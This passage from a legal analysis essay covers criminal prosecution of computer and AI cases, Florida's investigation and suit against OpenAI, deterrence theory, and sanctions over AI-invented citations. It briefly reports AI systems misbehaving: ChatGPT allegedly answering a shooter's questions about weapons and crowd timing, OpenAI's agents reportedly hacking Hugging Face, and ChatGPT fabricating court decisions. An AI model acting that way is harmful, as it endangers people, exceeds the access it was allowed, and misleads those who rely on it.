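The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, despite Anthropic's win in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels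 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the full court rehears the case or the Supreme Court steps in, the panel's reading of the 2018 act will apply to the next AI company that the Pentagon excludes under it, because Congress sends all such challenges to the same court.

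## Criminal prosecution as a way to set limits

Unlike the Pentagon's label, which lost Anthropic business, a criminal test case usually puts someone at risk of prison. Since the 1980s, American prosecutors have repeatedly used old or loosely worded statutes against new uses of computers, and the people they charged bore most of the burden of finding out what those statutes meant.

### Why criminal cases are different

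A civil claimant only has to show that its version of the facts is probably true, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence leaves jurors about 70% sure that an executive knew of a danger, they should find for an injured customer who sues, but acquit the executive of a crime.

Prosecutors usually also have to prove a guilty state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. In some fields, including copyright, the defendant must also have known that the conduct was unlawful. For other crimes, it is enough that the defendant was reckless, meaning they consciously ignored a serious risk.

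A criminal statute is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide. Courts apply this test more strictly than they apply the fair notice rule in civil cases. If a statute is valid but its meaning is doubtful, judges should prefer the reading that favours the defendant, under the rule of lenity. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. Federal law made it a crime to move a stolen "vehicle" across state lines, and prosecutors argued that an aeroplane was one. Justice Holmes wrote that the word makes people think of something that moves on land, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

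The rules on appeals also affect which legal questions get answered. A convicted defendant can appeal, and prosecutors can appeal if a judge throws out a charge before trial. But prosecutors cannot appeal a jury's acquittal, so an acquittal leaves the statute as unclear as it was.

Most cases never reach trial, because about nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty. Suppose a programmer thinks a judge will probably reject the prosecution's reading of a statute, and puts the chance of conviction at 30%. If a conviction would mean seven years (84 months) in prison, the expected sentence from going to trial is 0.3 × 84, or about 25 months. Programmers in this position will often accept an offer of six months for a guilty plea, even though they probably broke no law.

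### From the internet worm to JSTOR

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from computer to computer through gaps in their security. He wanted to show that the gaps existed. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy, but Morris had set it to install another anyway one time in seven, in case administrators faked the answer. That rate was far too high, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. The clean-up cost from $200 to more than $53,000 at each site.

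Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking statute, which punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused damage. Morris said he had not intended any damage, but the Second Circuit held in 1991 that prosecutors only had to prove he had intended the access. His sentence of probation, community service and a $10,050 fine stood. In 1994 Congress rewrote the provision to distinguish deliberate damage from reckless damage.

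David LaMacchia, a student at MIT, ran a free online bulletin board where people exchanged copies of commercial software such as Excel and SimCity 2000. Criminal copyright law then covered only infringement for profit, so prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, under a 1952 statute. They put the software companies' losses at more than $1 million. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case in December 1994. He thought LaMacchia had behaved badly, but the government's theory would also have made it a crime to copy a single program at home. He suggested that Congress could change the law, and in 1997 it passed the No Electronic Theft Act, which made some wilful copying a crime even if nobody profits.

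Dmitry Sklyarov was a Russian programmer whose employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. Buyers could use it to make backups or pirate copies. The program was legal in Russia, but the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned the sale of such tools in the United States. FBI agents arrested Sklyarov in Las Vegas in July 2001, after he spoke at a hacker conference. Adobe, which had complained to the FBI, called for his release a week later in response to protests. Prosecutors eventually let him go home in return for his testimony and tried the company instead.

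A California jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002. The judge had told the jurors they could convict only if the company knew it was breaking the law. The foreman said afterwards that they thought the product was illegal but did not believe ElcomSoft had meant to break the law. Earlier that year, the judge had read the statute broadly and rejected ElcomSoft's constitutional objections. Because of the acquittal, no appeals court reviewed his reading.

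In 2006 Lori Drew helped create a false profile of a teenage boy on the social network MySpace. The profile was used to befriend and then insult a 13-year-old neighbour, Megan Meier, who killed herself. Prosecutors in Missouri, where both families lived, found no state crime to charge Drew with. A federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, where MySpace kept its servers, then charged her with hacking. He reasoned that because MySpace's terms of service required truthful information, anyone who registered with a false name had accessed its computers without authorisation.

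The jury convicted Drew of three misdemeanours, but Judge George Wu set the verdict aside in 2009. If every deliberate breach of a website's terms were a crime, he wrote, the statute would be too vague to enforce. It would cover people who lie about their height on a dating site and parents who ask neighbours online to buy Girl Scout biscuits. By then, Missouri's legislature had extended its harassment law to electronic messages.

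Andrew Auernheimer and a friend found that an AT&T website would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who entered the device's identification number. In 2010 they collected about 114,000 addresses by guessing numbers, and gave them to a news site. Auernheimer was sentenced to 41 months in prison and had served about a year when the Third Circuit vacated his conviction in April 2014. The court did so because prosecutors had tried him in New Jersey, although neither man had been there and AT&T's servers were in Texas and Georgia. The judges said they saw no evidence of a breached password or similar barrier, but did not decide whether the access was illegal.

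Aaron Swartz, a programmer and campaigner for free access to research, downloaded millions of academic articles from the JSTOR archive through MIT's network in 2010 and 2011. When administrators blocked his laptop, he changed its identifying details and later connected it in a wiring closet. JSTOR got the files back, settled with him and did not want a prosecution. Federal prosecutors still brought charges, which grew to 13 felonies, including wire fraud and hacking. He refused a plea deal in which they would have recommended a few months in prison. He killed himself in January 2013, before trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Members of Congress proposed Aaron's Law, which would have removed breaches of terms of service from the hacking statute, but it never passed.

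### Van Buren and the 2022 policy

The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute's main terms in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted about $5,000 from a man working with the FBI to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren was allowed to use the database for police work, so prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorised access by using it for a private purpose.

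The Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to that person, so the reason for the search does not matter. The majority said the government's reading would have made it a crime for employees to check the news on a work computer if their employer's rules forbade it. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits, or contracts and written policies can too.

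In the bribed police officer's case, the justices considered the millions of people whom the same reading of the statute would cover, as Stearns had in LaMacchia's case and Wu in Drew's. Schauer would expect a defendant like the officer to produce a harsh rule. The doctrines on unclear criminal statutes help prevent that by making a judge ask how a law would apply to people who are not in court.

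In May 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people who test computer security in good faith, or who merely break a website's terms of service, for example by embellishing an online dating profile. This policy goes further than *Van Buren* in some respects, but defendants cannot enforce it in court and a later attorney general can withdraw it. It also has no effect on state prosecutors.

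Drew, Auernheimer and Swartz all faced charges before these changes. The Court did not decide *Van Buren* until the statute was 35 years old, partly because many earlier defendants had pleaded guilty or won on other grounds.

### Anderegg and private possession

Prosecutions over generative AI have mostly concerned users. The most important constitutional ruling in these cases so far came in the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to the government's account in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), he installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components so that it could depict genitals, and made hundreds of sexual images of young children. He allegedly sent some to a minor on Instagram and explained how he had made them. Meta reported the account in October 2023. The government concedes that the images show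 no real child and that nobody can link them to one.

Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. Obscenity, a narrow category of sexual material without serious value, generally has no First Amendment protection. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may possess it in their own homes. In 1990 the Court made an exception for abuse images of real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to treat virtual images the same way, because making them harms no child.

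Chief Judge James Peterson of the federal district court therefore dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld his decision. Its judges had "some concerns" about the older cases, since today's realistic images were hardly imaginable in 2002. But they wrote that the Supreme Court had drawn the lines and "we are not free to redraw them ourselves".

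*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the decision shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The government's best new argument is that investigators can no longer easily tell images of real children from generated ones. The Court rejected a version of this argument in 2002, when it was mostly a prediction.

The ruling binds federal judges only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it protects only private possession of images that show no real child. A person who generates an image at home also produces it, and Anderegg still faces the production charge, so he could go to prison for making images even though he has a constitutional right to keep them.

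Other possession prosecutions have succeeded. The US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026) reports on a Utah man whose phone contained digitally altered abuse images. Federal law treats an altered photograph that shows an identifiable child much like an ordinary abuse image. States also have their own laws. Florida made AI-generated abuse images a second-degree felony in March 2026, and one man there was sentenced to 135 years for a collection that was partly AI-generated.

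### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed a law against sexual fakes of adults before prosecutors had to stretch existing laws to cover them. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an image made with AI. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such an image.

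In September 2026, James Strahler became the first person sentenced in a case under the Take It Down Act. He received 15 years, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. The act's maximum sentences are so low that most of his sentence probably reflects the other offences. The case shows that prosecutors can use the act but does little to clarify the act's limits, since a judge did not need to decide whether a single tasteless fake by someone who threatened nobody would violate it.

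Prosecutors need no new law to charge many other uses of AI. A Florida man was sentenced to 47 months in prison in November 2026 for a cryptocurrency fraud of about $260,000 in which he used AI to imitate a popular streamer's voice (US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026)). He would have committed the same crime if he had tricked investors by imitating the voice without AI.

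### Florida's accomplice theory

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, with murder and intend to seek the death penalty, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*. His trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026. Court filings list more than 200 AI messages as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

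Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced on 21 April 2026 that he was also investigating OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). He said Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use, and when the most people would be on campus.

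Uthmeier's theory rests on Florida's accomplice law. Anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime that somebody then commits or attempts is a principal in the first degree, as he explained in remarks quoted in Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. An accomplice to murder can therefore receive the same sentence as the killer. To convict OpenAI or one of its employees on this theory, prosecutors would have to prove three things.

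1. *A crime.* Somebody committed or attempted murder. This should be the easiest element to prove.
2. *Help or encouragement.* The defendant did or said something that assisted the crime. ChatGPT's answers may have been useful to the gunman, but prosecutors would have to treat a program's output as an act of the company, or find an earlier human act that counts as help.
3. *Intent.* The defendant wanted the crime to happen. Uthmeier's summary of the law leaves this out, but Florida's standard jury instructions require a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done".

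OpenAI disputes the last two. Its spokesperson, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers available in many public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She called it a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. The company also says it gave the police information about the suspect's account after the shooting.

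The second element could be decided either way. A fact can help a criminal even if it is public, so its availability elsewhere on the internet is not a complete defence. But it is harder to infer a criminal purpose from the answers when the facts are public. A gun-shop assistant who tells a customer which ammunition fits a pistol has helped him, but she is not an accomplice to any crime he then commits unless she wanted him to commit it.

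### Who would hold the intent?

ChatGPT cannot be a defendant, because Florida law does not treat software as a person. Its answers also provide no evidence that it wanted the user to succeed. Sheppard (2026), a criminal defence lawyer, thinks in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* that a human who gave the same answers would be an accomplice, but that a program has no stake in the result and no desire for the user to succeed. Uthmeier's comparison of the chatbot with a person therefore assumes a desire that the chatbot lacks.

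An employee who had read the messages, understood the plan and decided to help would have the required intent. No public evidence so far suggests that such an employee exists. The answers were automatic, and OpenAI says it contacted the police only after the attack.

The executives who designed and released the product are Uthmeier's more likely targets. At his press conference, he said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". In line with that aim, his subpoena demands two years of policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes, along with organisational charts and lists of employees. But these records could mainly show that managers knew some users might plan violence. Just Security notes that aiding and abetting typically requires the purpose of making the crime succeed, not just knowledge of it.

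A company has no mind of its own, so prosecutors normally attribute to it the intent of an employee who acted on its behalf. Some courts have also combined what several employees knew. Prosecutors could use that method to show that OpenAI as a whole knew of a danger, but not that it wanted someone to die.

Sheppard compares the developers' position with *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He gave them no special help and charged them no more than anyone else, so the court held that he had not intended to further their business. Sheppard finds this result unsatisfactory for AI and asks whether the law should punish the functional equivalent of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full information about a likely crime and helps anyway. She acknowledges that this leaves open whom to punish and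 how.

Recklessness or negligence would be easier to prove than intent. Law professors interviewed for Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) considered these the most plausible charges. Such charges are often misdemeanours, although Florida treats manslaughter by culpable negligence as a felony. One of the professors, Matthew Tokson, said a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk but did not take it seriously enough.

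Earlier product cases show how hard that is. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto. Prosecutors argued that the company knew the fuel tank was dangerous and saved money by not fixing it, but the jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video. A prosecutor in Florida would also have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths, even though Ikner himself decided to shoot.

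A February 2026 shooting in British Columbia might raise the question of knowledge more directly. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter's account months earlier, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had considered alerting the police but the company decided against it. That would be evidence that specific employees had noticed the user, but not that any of them wanted an attack, so even there a charge of recklessness would fit better than Uthmeier's accomplice theory.

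In September, Uthmeier said he would ask for new laws to punish companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). A prosecutor confident in the existing law would have less need of a new one, though Uthmeier may only want heavier penalties. A new crime could not apply to a shooting in 2025, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

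### Florida's civil suit and the request to limit development

On 1 June 2026, Uthmeier also filed a civil suit, which does not depend on murderous intent, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and reliability and of releasing it carelessly. The office says that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted", but uses the phrase to support claims about consumer deception and public nuisance. It wants to hold Altman personally liable because he allegedly directed the product's design and safety policies. The state seeks damages, changes to the product and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). When it announced the suit,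 the office said that the criminal investigation was continuing.

Florida and OpenAI first spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint cites a federal law on children's online privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and had cited the federal law as a standard of conduct, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court agreed that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September.

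On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists further requests, including limits on the chatbot's use of first-person language and on features that prolong conversations. The motion cites the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and attempted attacks on government websites. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion also relies on news of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which are not known to have caused real harm.

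OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models and called for government action. Florida uses this against the company in its motion, saying that OpenAI has asked the government "to tie them to the mast". OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Both arguments have some force. Supporting a general rule does not mean a company should accept one alone while its competitors continue. But Florida can ask a court to stop a danger at one developer without suing the rest.

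The request on model development looks like the weakest part of the motion. The lawsuit concerns what OpenAI told Florida's consumers and sold to them, whereas the agents did their damage elsewhere and mostly to other computer systems. OpenAI could also argue that a county judge in Florida should not supervise research in California. And the judge would have to define an adequate guardrail precisely enough for OpenAI to obey. The FTC's order against LabMD failed because it lacked that precision. The requests about children and advertising are closer to what state consumer courts usually decide. News outlets had reported no ruling on the motion by early December.

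Private claimants are testing similar questions in three suits over the shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss them, arguing that nobody should be liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow of one victim replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). She can point to *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which an appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader used it to commit three murders. But OpenAI will not concede that it intended to help criminals, as that publisher did for the purposes of the ruling.

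### Prosecuting users and prosecuting developers

| Defendant | Statute and how prosecutors used it | Clarity of harm | Result | Who corrected the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, student | Hacking law, for unintended damage | Clear: crashed computers | Conviction upheld, 1991 | Congress, 1994 |
| LaMacchia, student | Wire fraud, for free copying | Disputed: lost sales | Dismissed, 1994 | Congress, 1997 |
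| Sklyarov and ElcomSoft, developers | Ban on tools that remove copy protection, for a program legal in Russia | Unclear: possible piracy | Company acquitted, 2002 | Nobody |
| Drew, user | Hacking law, for breaking terms of service | Very clear, but not a computer harm | Verdict set aside, 2009 | Trial judge; Missouri changed its harassment law |
| Auernheimer, user | Hacking law, for collecting exposed addresses | Moderate: loss of privacy | Vacated on venue, 2014 | Nobody in his case |
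| Swartz, user | Hacking law and wire fraud, for mass downloading | Disputed: JSTOR had settled | Charges dropped after his death, 2013 | Nobody in his case |
| Van Buren, police officer | Hacking law, for misusing permitted access | Clear abuse of office | Hacking conviction reversed, 2021 | Supreme Court |
| Anderegg, user | Obscenity law, for private possession of AI images | Clear for the alleged sending to a minor; disputed for possession | Possession charge dismissed; three remain | Supreme Court could revise its precedents |
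| Strahler, user | Take It Down Act and other laws, little stretching | Clear: many victims | 15 years, 2026 | Congress had written the rule first |
| OpenAI, developer | Accomplice law, for a chatbot's answers | Very clear, but the cause is disputed | Criminal investigation opened, 2026 | Uthmeier wants new legislation |

The severity of the harm is a poor guide to whether a prosecution will succeed. Drew's case involved the death of a child, but it failed because the statute did not address that harm. Florida's investigation has the same weakness, because the severity of the shooting does not help prosecutors show that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

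A user who commits a crime with AI usually leaves good evidence of intent. Anderegg allegedly chose his prompts and added instructions to exclude adults from the images, and the man in the streamer fraud used a false voice and obtained other people's money. These cases rarely establish what developers must do, because the court has no reason to ask whether the model should have refused.

Developers are easiest to prosecute when they build a product for criminals, because its purpose is obvious. A Ukrainian developer ran OnlyFake, a website that used AI to produce false identity documents. A federal judge in Manhattan decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

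Companies are much harder to prosecute over general-purpose products, as two cases in Just Security's guide show. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited advertisements for prostitution to hide their meaning and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own checks. Juries and judges could infer that the managers wanted the illegal business to continue, and several pleaded guilty or were convicted. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case against FedEx four days into the trial in 2016.

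The guide draws three tests from the contrast: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company shaped its business around criminals. ChatGPT's alleged answers were more specific help than a parcel delivery because they responded to one man's questions. On the other two tests, OpenAI looks much more like FedEx, unless the subpoenaed records show that it knowingly kept a feature because dangerous users liked it.

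UPS had settled allegations similar to those against FedEx for $40 million, so it never found out whether it would have won. An AI developer facing a criminal charge would also have to choose between settling and going to trial, and its investors and customers might leave before a trial. If it settled, other developers would probably start reporting more conversations to the police, although no court would have decided that the law required it.

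## Whether making an example of a few deters the rest

General deterrence is the effect of one party's punishment on the conduct of others, as when a settlement leads other developers to change their practices. Agencies that can pursue only a few violators depend on it. The FTC named only five businesses in Operation AI Comply and presumably hoped that many other advertisers would review their own claims.

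The standard account comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an economic choice. A person who thinks this way compares the gain from a violation, *x*, with the size of the sanction, *T*, multiplied by its probability, *p*. The threat deters the violation when

*p* × *T* > *x*

Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping a legally required safety test, and has a one in ten chance of paying a $50 million fine for it. The expected fine is $5 million, which is less than the saving, so the developer skips the test. It would run the test if the fine were more than $100 million, or if the chance of paying the original fine were more than one in five. Raising the fine is much cheaper for the government than raising the chance of paying it, because more investigations require more investigators.

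Very large penalties have limits, however, because a company cannot pay more than it has. At the maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement, damages for about 6,700 works would ruin a company worth $1 billion, so the threat of further damages would not deter it from infringing more. Some agencies also lack the power to impose large penalties. When the FTC pursues a first violation of Section 5, *T* consists mainly of legal fees, bad publicity and the burden of the order.

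### What the condition leaves out

People respond to how likely they think enforcement is, which may be far from how likely it actually is. A widely reported case can make enforcement seem more likely than it is, which is much of the reason for making an example of somebody. But that impression may fade if no further cases follow, and a small developer may never hear of the first one.

Delay also weakens a threat. The Ross case took six years to get from the complaint to an appeal ruling. If a start-up discounts future money at 15% a year, a fine of 50 due in six years is equivalent to a fine of about 22 today. Its managers may also expect to have sold the company by then.

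A company may doubt that its conduct is illegal. If it thinks there is only a 60% chance that a court will accept the agency's reading of the law, the expected fine falls by 40%.

Finally, many people obey a law simply because it is the law, without making the calculation. Others treat the penalty as a cost of doing business and will keep violating the law if that is profitable enough. Competitors might see even the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement that way, since Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors.

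### Concentrating enforcement on a few

An agency with a small budget can sometimes deter more violations by ignoring most of the industry. Suppose 100 firms each gain 10 from a violation, the fine is 50, and the agency can investigate ten firms a year. If it picks them at random from all 100, each firm faces a 10% chance of a fine, which costs it 5 on average. That is less than the gain from the violation, so no firm complies.

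Now suppose the agency announces that it will investigate only firms from a particular group of 40. Each has a 25% chance of an investigation and an expected fine of 12.5, so all 40 comply. The other 60 face no risk of investigation and go on as before.

| Firms in the announced group | Chance of investigation | Expected fine | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| 49 | 20.4% | 10.2 | 49 |
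| 40 | 25% | 12.5 | 40 |
| 10 | 100% | 50 | 10 |

The best group has 49 members, because at 50 the expected fine only equals the gain. A much smaller group wastes investigations on firms that a weaker threat would have deterred.

The idea comes from *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010). In the paper's example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so 50 citizens commit crimes. If they check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 crime-prone citizens with blue eyes do. The crackdown works, even though eye colour is unrelated to crime, because half the population is now certain to be caught if they commit one.

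Earlier writers explained crackdowns as a bluff, a show of force that leads people to overestimate the risk for some time afterwards. The newer theory doesn't require anyone to misjudge the risk.

Concentrating investigations can also reduce deterrence. Suppose half of 100 firms gain 4 from the violation and the other half 40. Spreading the investigations evenly produces an expected fine of 5, which deters all 50 firms with the smaller gain. A crackdown on 40 firms, chosen without knowing their gains, would deter only the 20 or so of them that gain 4. As Eeckhout and colleagues show, a crackdown helps when a little enforcement deters almost no one and more of it deters many. If the first few investigations produce most of the deterrence, the agency should spread them out.

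The threat works only if the agency announces its 40 targets. If it picks them in secret, each firm sees a 40% chance of being in the group and a 25% chance of being investigated if it is, which makes 10% overall. That is the same as before, so nobody complies. Firms must also be unable to leave the group, for example by moving to another country. An unclear rule weakens the threat. If firms see a 60% chance that the courts will support the agency, the expected fine in the group of 40 falls from 12.5 to 7.5, and the agency has to shrink the group below 30 before anyone complies.

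Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory using data from Belgian roads. Police in East Flanders announced which stretch of highway they would monitor by radar during a particular six-hour period, but hid the radar. The researchers compared these announced checks with unannounced ones, using records from 2000 to 2003 that covered 6.5 million vehicles and 206,146 tickets. They estimated that a little more enforcement would have saved lives worth about as much as it cost. However, drivers knew the speed limit, and the police rotated the checks with no apparent connection to where people sped.

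Operation AI Comply was a different kind of crackdown, because the public learned the targets' names only when the cases were over or under way. The FTC came closer to the theory when it sent letters to particular companies about its written rule on fake reviews, telling them that it was watching. An agency could probably even choose its group at random, because chance is not one of the grounds for selection that American courts forbid.

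### Pollution fines

The best evidence that one company's punishment affects others comes from water pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied how American paper mills responded when a regulator fined one of them. An additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on the other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill.

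Shimshack and Ward attribute a fine's effect on other mills to the regulator's reputation. When one mill is fined, others in the same state learn that the regulator is willing to punish. Studying only the fined mill would miss most of the benefit.

Conditions at the mills were unusually favourable to deterrence. Each mill has a permit that sets numerical limits on its discharges, and it must measure and report them regularly. Managers therefore know when they are in violation and that the regulator can find out. They are mainly unsure whether the regulator will act, and a single fine removes much of that doubt. Other developers would learn less from a fine for a badly tested chatbot, because they would still not know how much testing the law requires or whether anyone would discover a failure.

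### The file-sharing suits

The American recording industry tried to deter a much larger group of people. After suing file-sharing services such as Napster, its trade association, the RIAA, began suing individual users in September 2003. By the following spring it had settled 437 cases for about $3,000 each, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *RIAA Sues More U.S. File Sharers As Study Shows Infringement In Decline* (2004). That averages about seven cents for each of the some 18 million people who were downloading music. If people knew the odds, Becker's condition would predict almost no deterrent effect.

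The first surveys found a large deterrent effect. In Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers*, a telephone survey of 1,358 people, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music had fallen by half since the lawsuits against file sharers began. A fifth of those who continued said they downloaded less often because of the suits. But respondents who had just read about lawsuits had an obvious reason to lie about breaking the law.

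*Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by tracking what 2,056 users of the file-sharing service Kazaa did in 2003 and 2004. The users were chosen from 6,000 of the service's most active. Their sharing fell after the legal threats, so the decline did not appear only in what people told interviewers. Heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones, which makes sense because the RIAA had said it would go after people who offered large numbers of songs. A heavy sharer could leave the target group by sharing fewer files, without stopping altogether.

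The suits still failed in their larger purpose, because a wide choice of music remained available on the network. Many people can copy a song from a single sharer, so deterring half the sharers may do little to reduce copying. By contrast, a paper mill that cuts its discharges makes the river cleaner whatever the other mills do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the industry might do better to try new ways of selling music.

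By spring 2004 the number of people who said they downloaded music had risen again, from 18 million to 23 million. The survey counted lawful and unlawful downloads together, so the rise could mean that fear of the lawsuits had worn off, that more people were buying songs from services such as iTunes, or both. About 17 million people said they had stopped downloading, and nearly six million of them gave the lawsuits as the reason.

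As with the sharers, deterring most AI developers does not make an unlawful feature unavailable, because anyone can still use it if one developer publishes an open model that has it. Deterrence works better for conduct that affects only a developer's own customers, such as false advertising.

### Invented citations after Mata v. Avianca

The best-known punishment for misusing generative AI came in June 2023. Two New York lawyers representing a man suing the airline Avianca had used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions, the two lawyers stood by the citations and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name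 appeared on a false opinion.

*Mata v. Avianca* was well suited to deter others. The case was reported around the world, and the rule was clear, since lawyers have always had to check what they cite. The software developer Simon Willison predicted at the time that it would "inoculate" other professionals against the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that prediction naive.

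Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* gave the total as 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 entries by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. It also counted the American entries that involve lawyers: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

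Courts continue to punish lawyers for AI errors. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes $3,000 in sanctions from a federal magistrate judge in Delaware.

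These totals do not prove that the sanctions had no effect, because far more lawyers now use AI. If lawyers filed 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 100,000 in another, and courts found 4 bad ones in the first and 361 in the second, the error rate would have fallen slightly. Nobody knows the real number of such briefs. In American Bar Association surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, roughly in line with the increase from 4 cases to 14. The jump to 207 in 2025 is harder to explain by growth in users, since their share could at most have roughly tripled again, but each user may have relied on AI for many more briefs.

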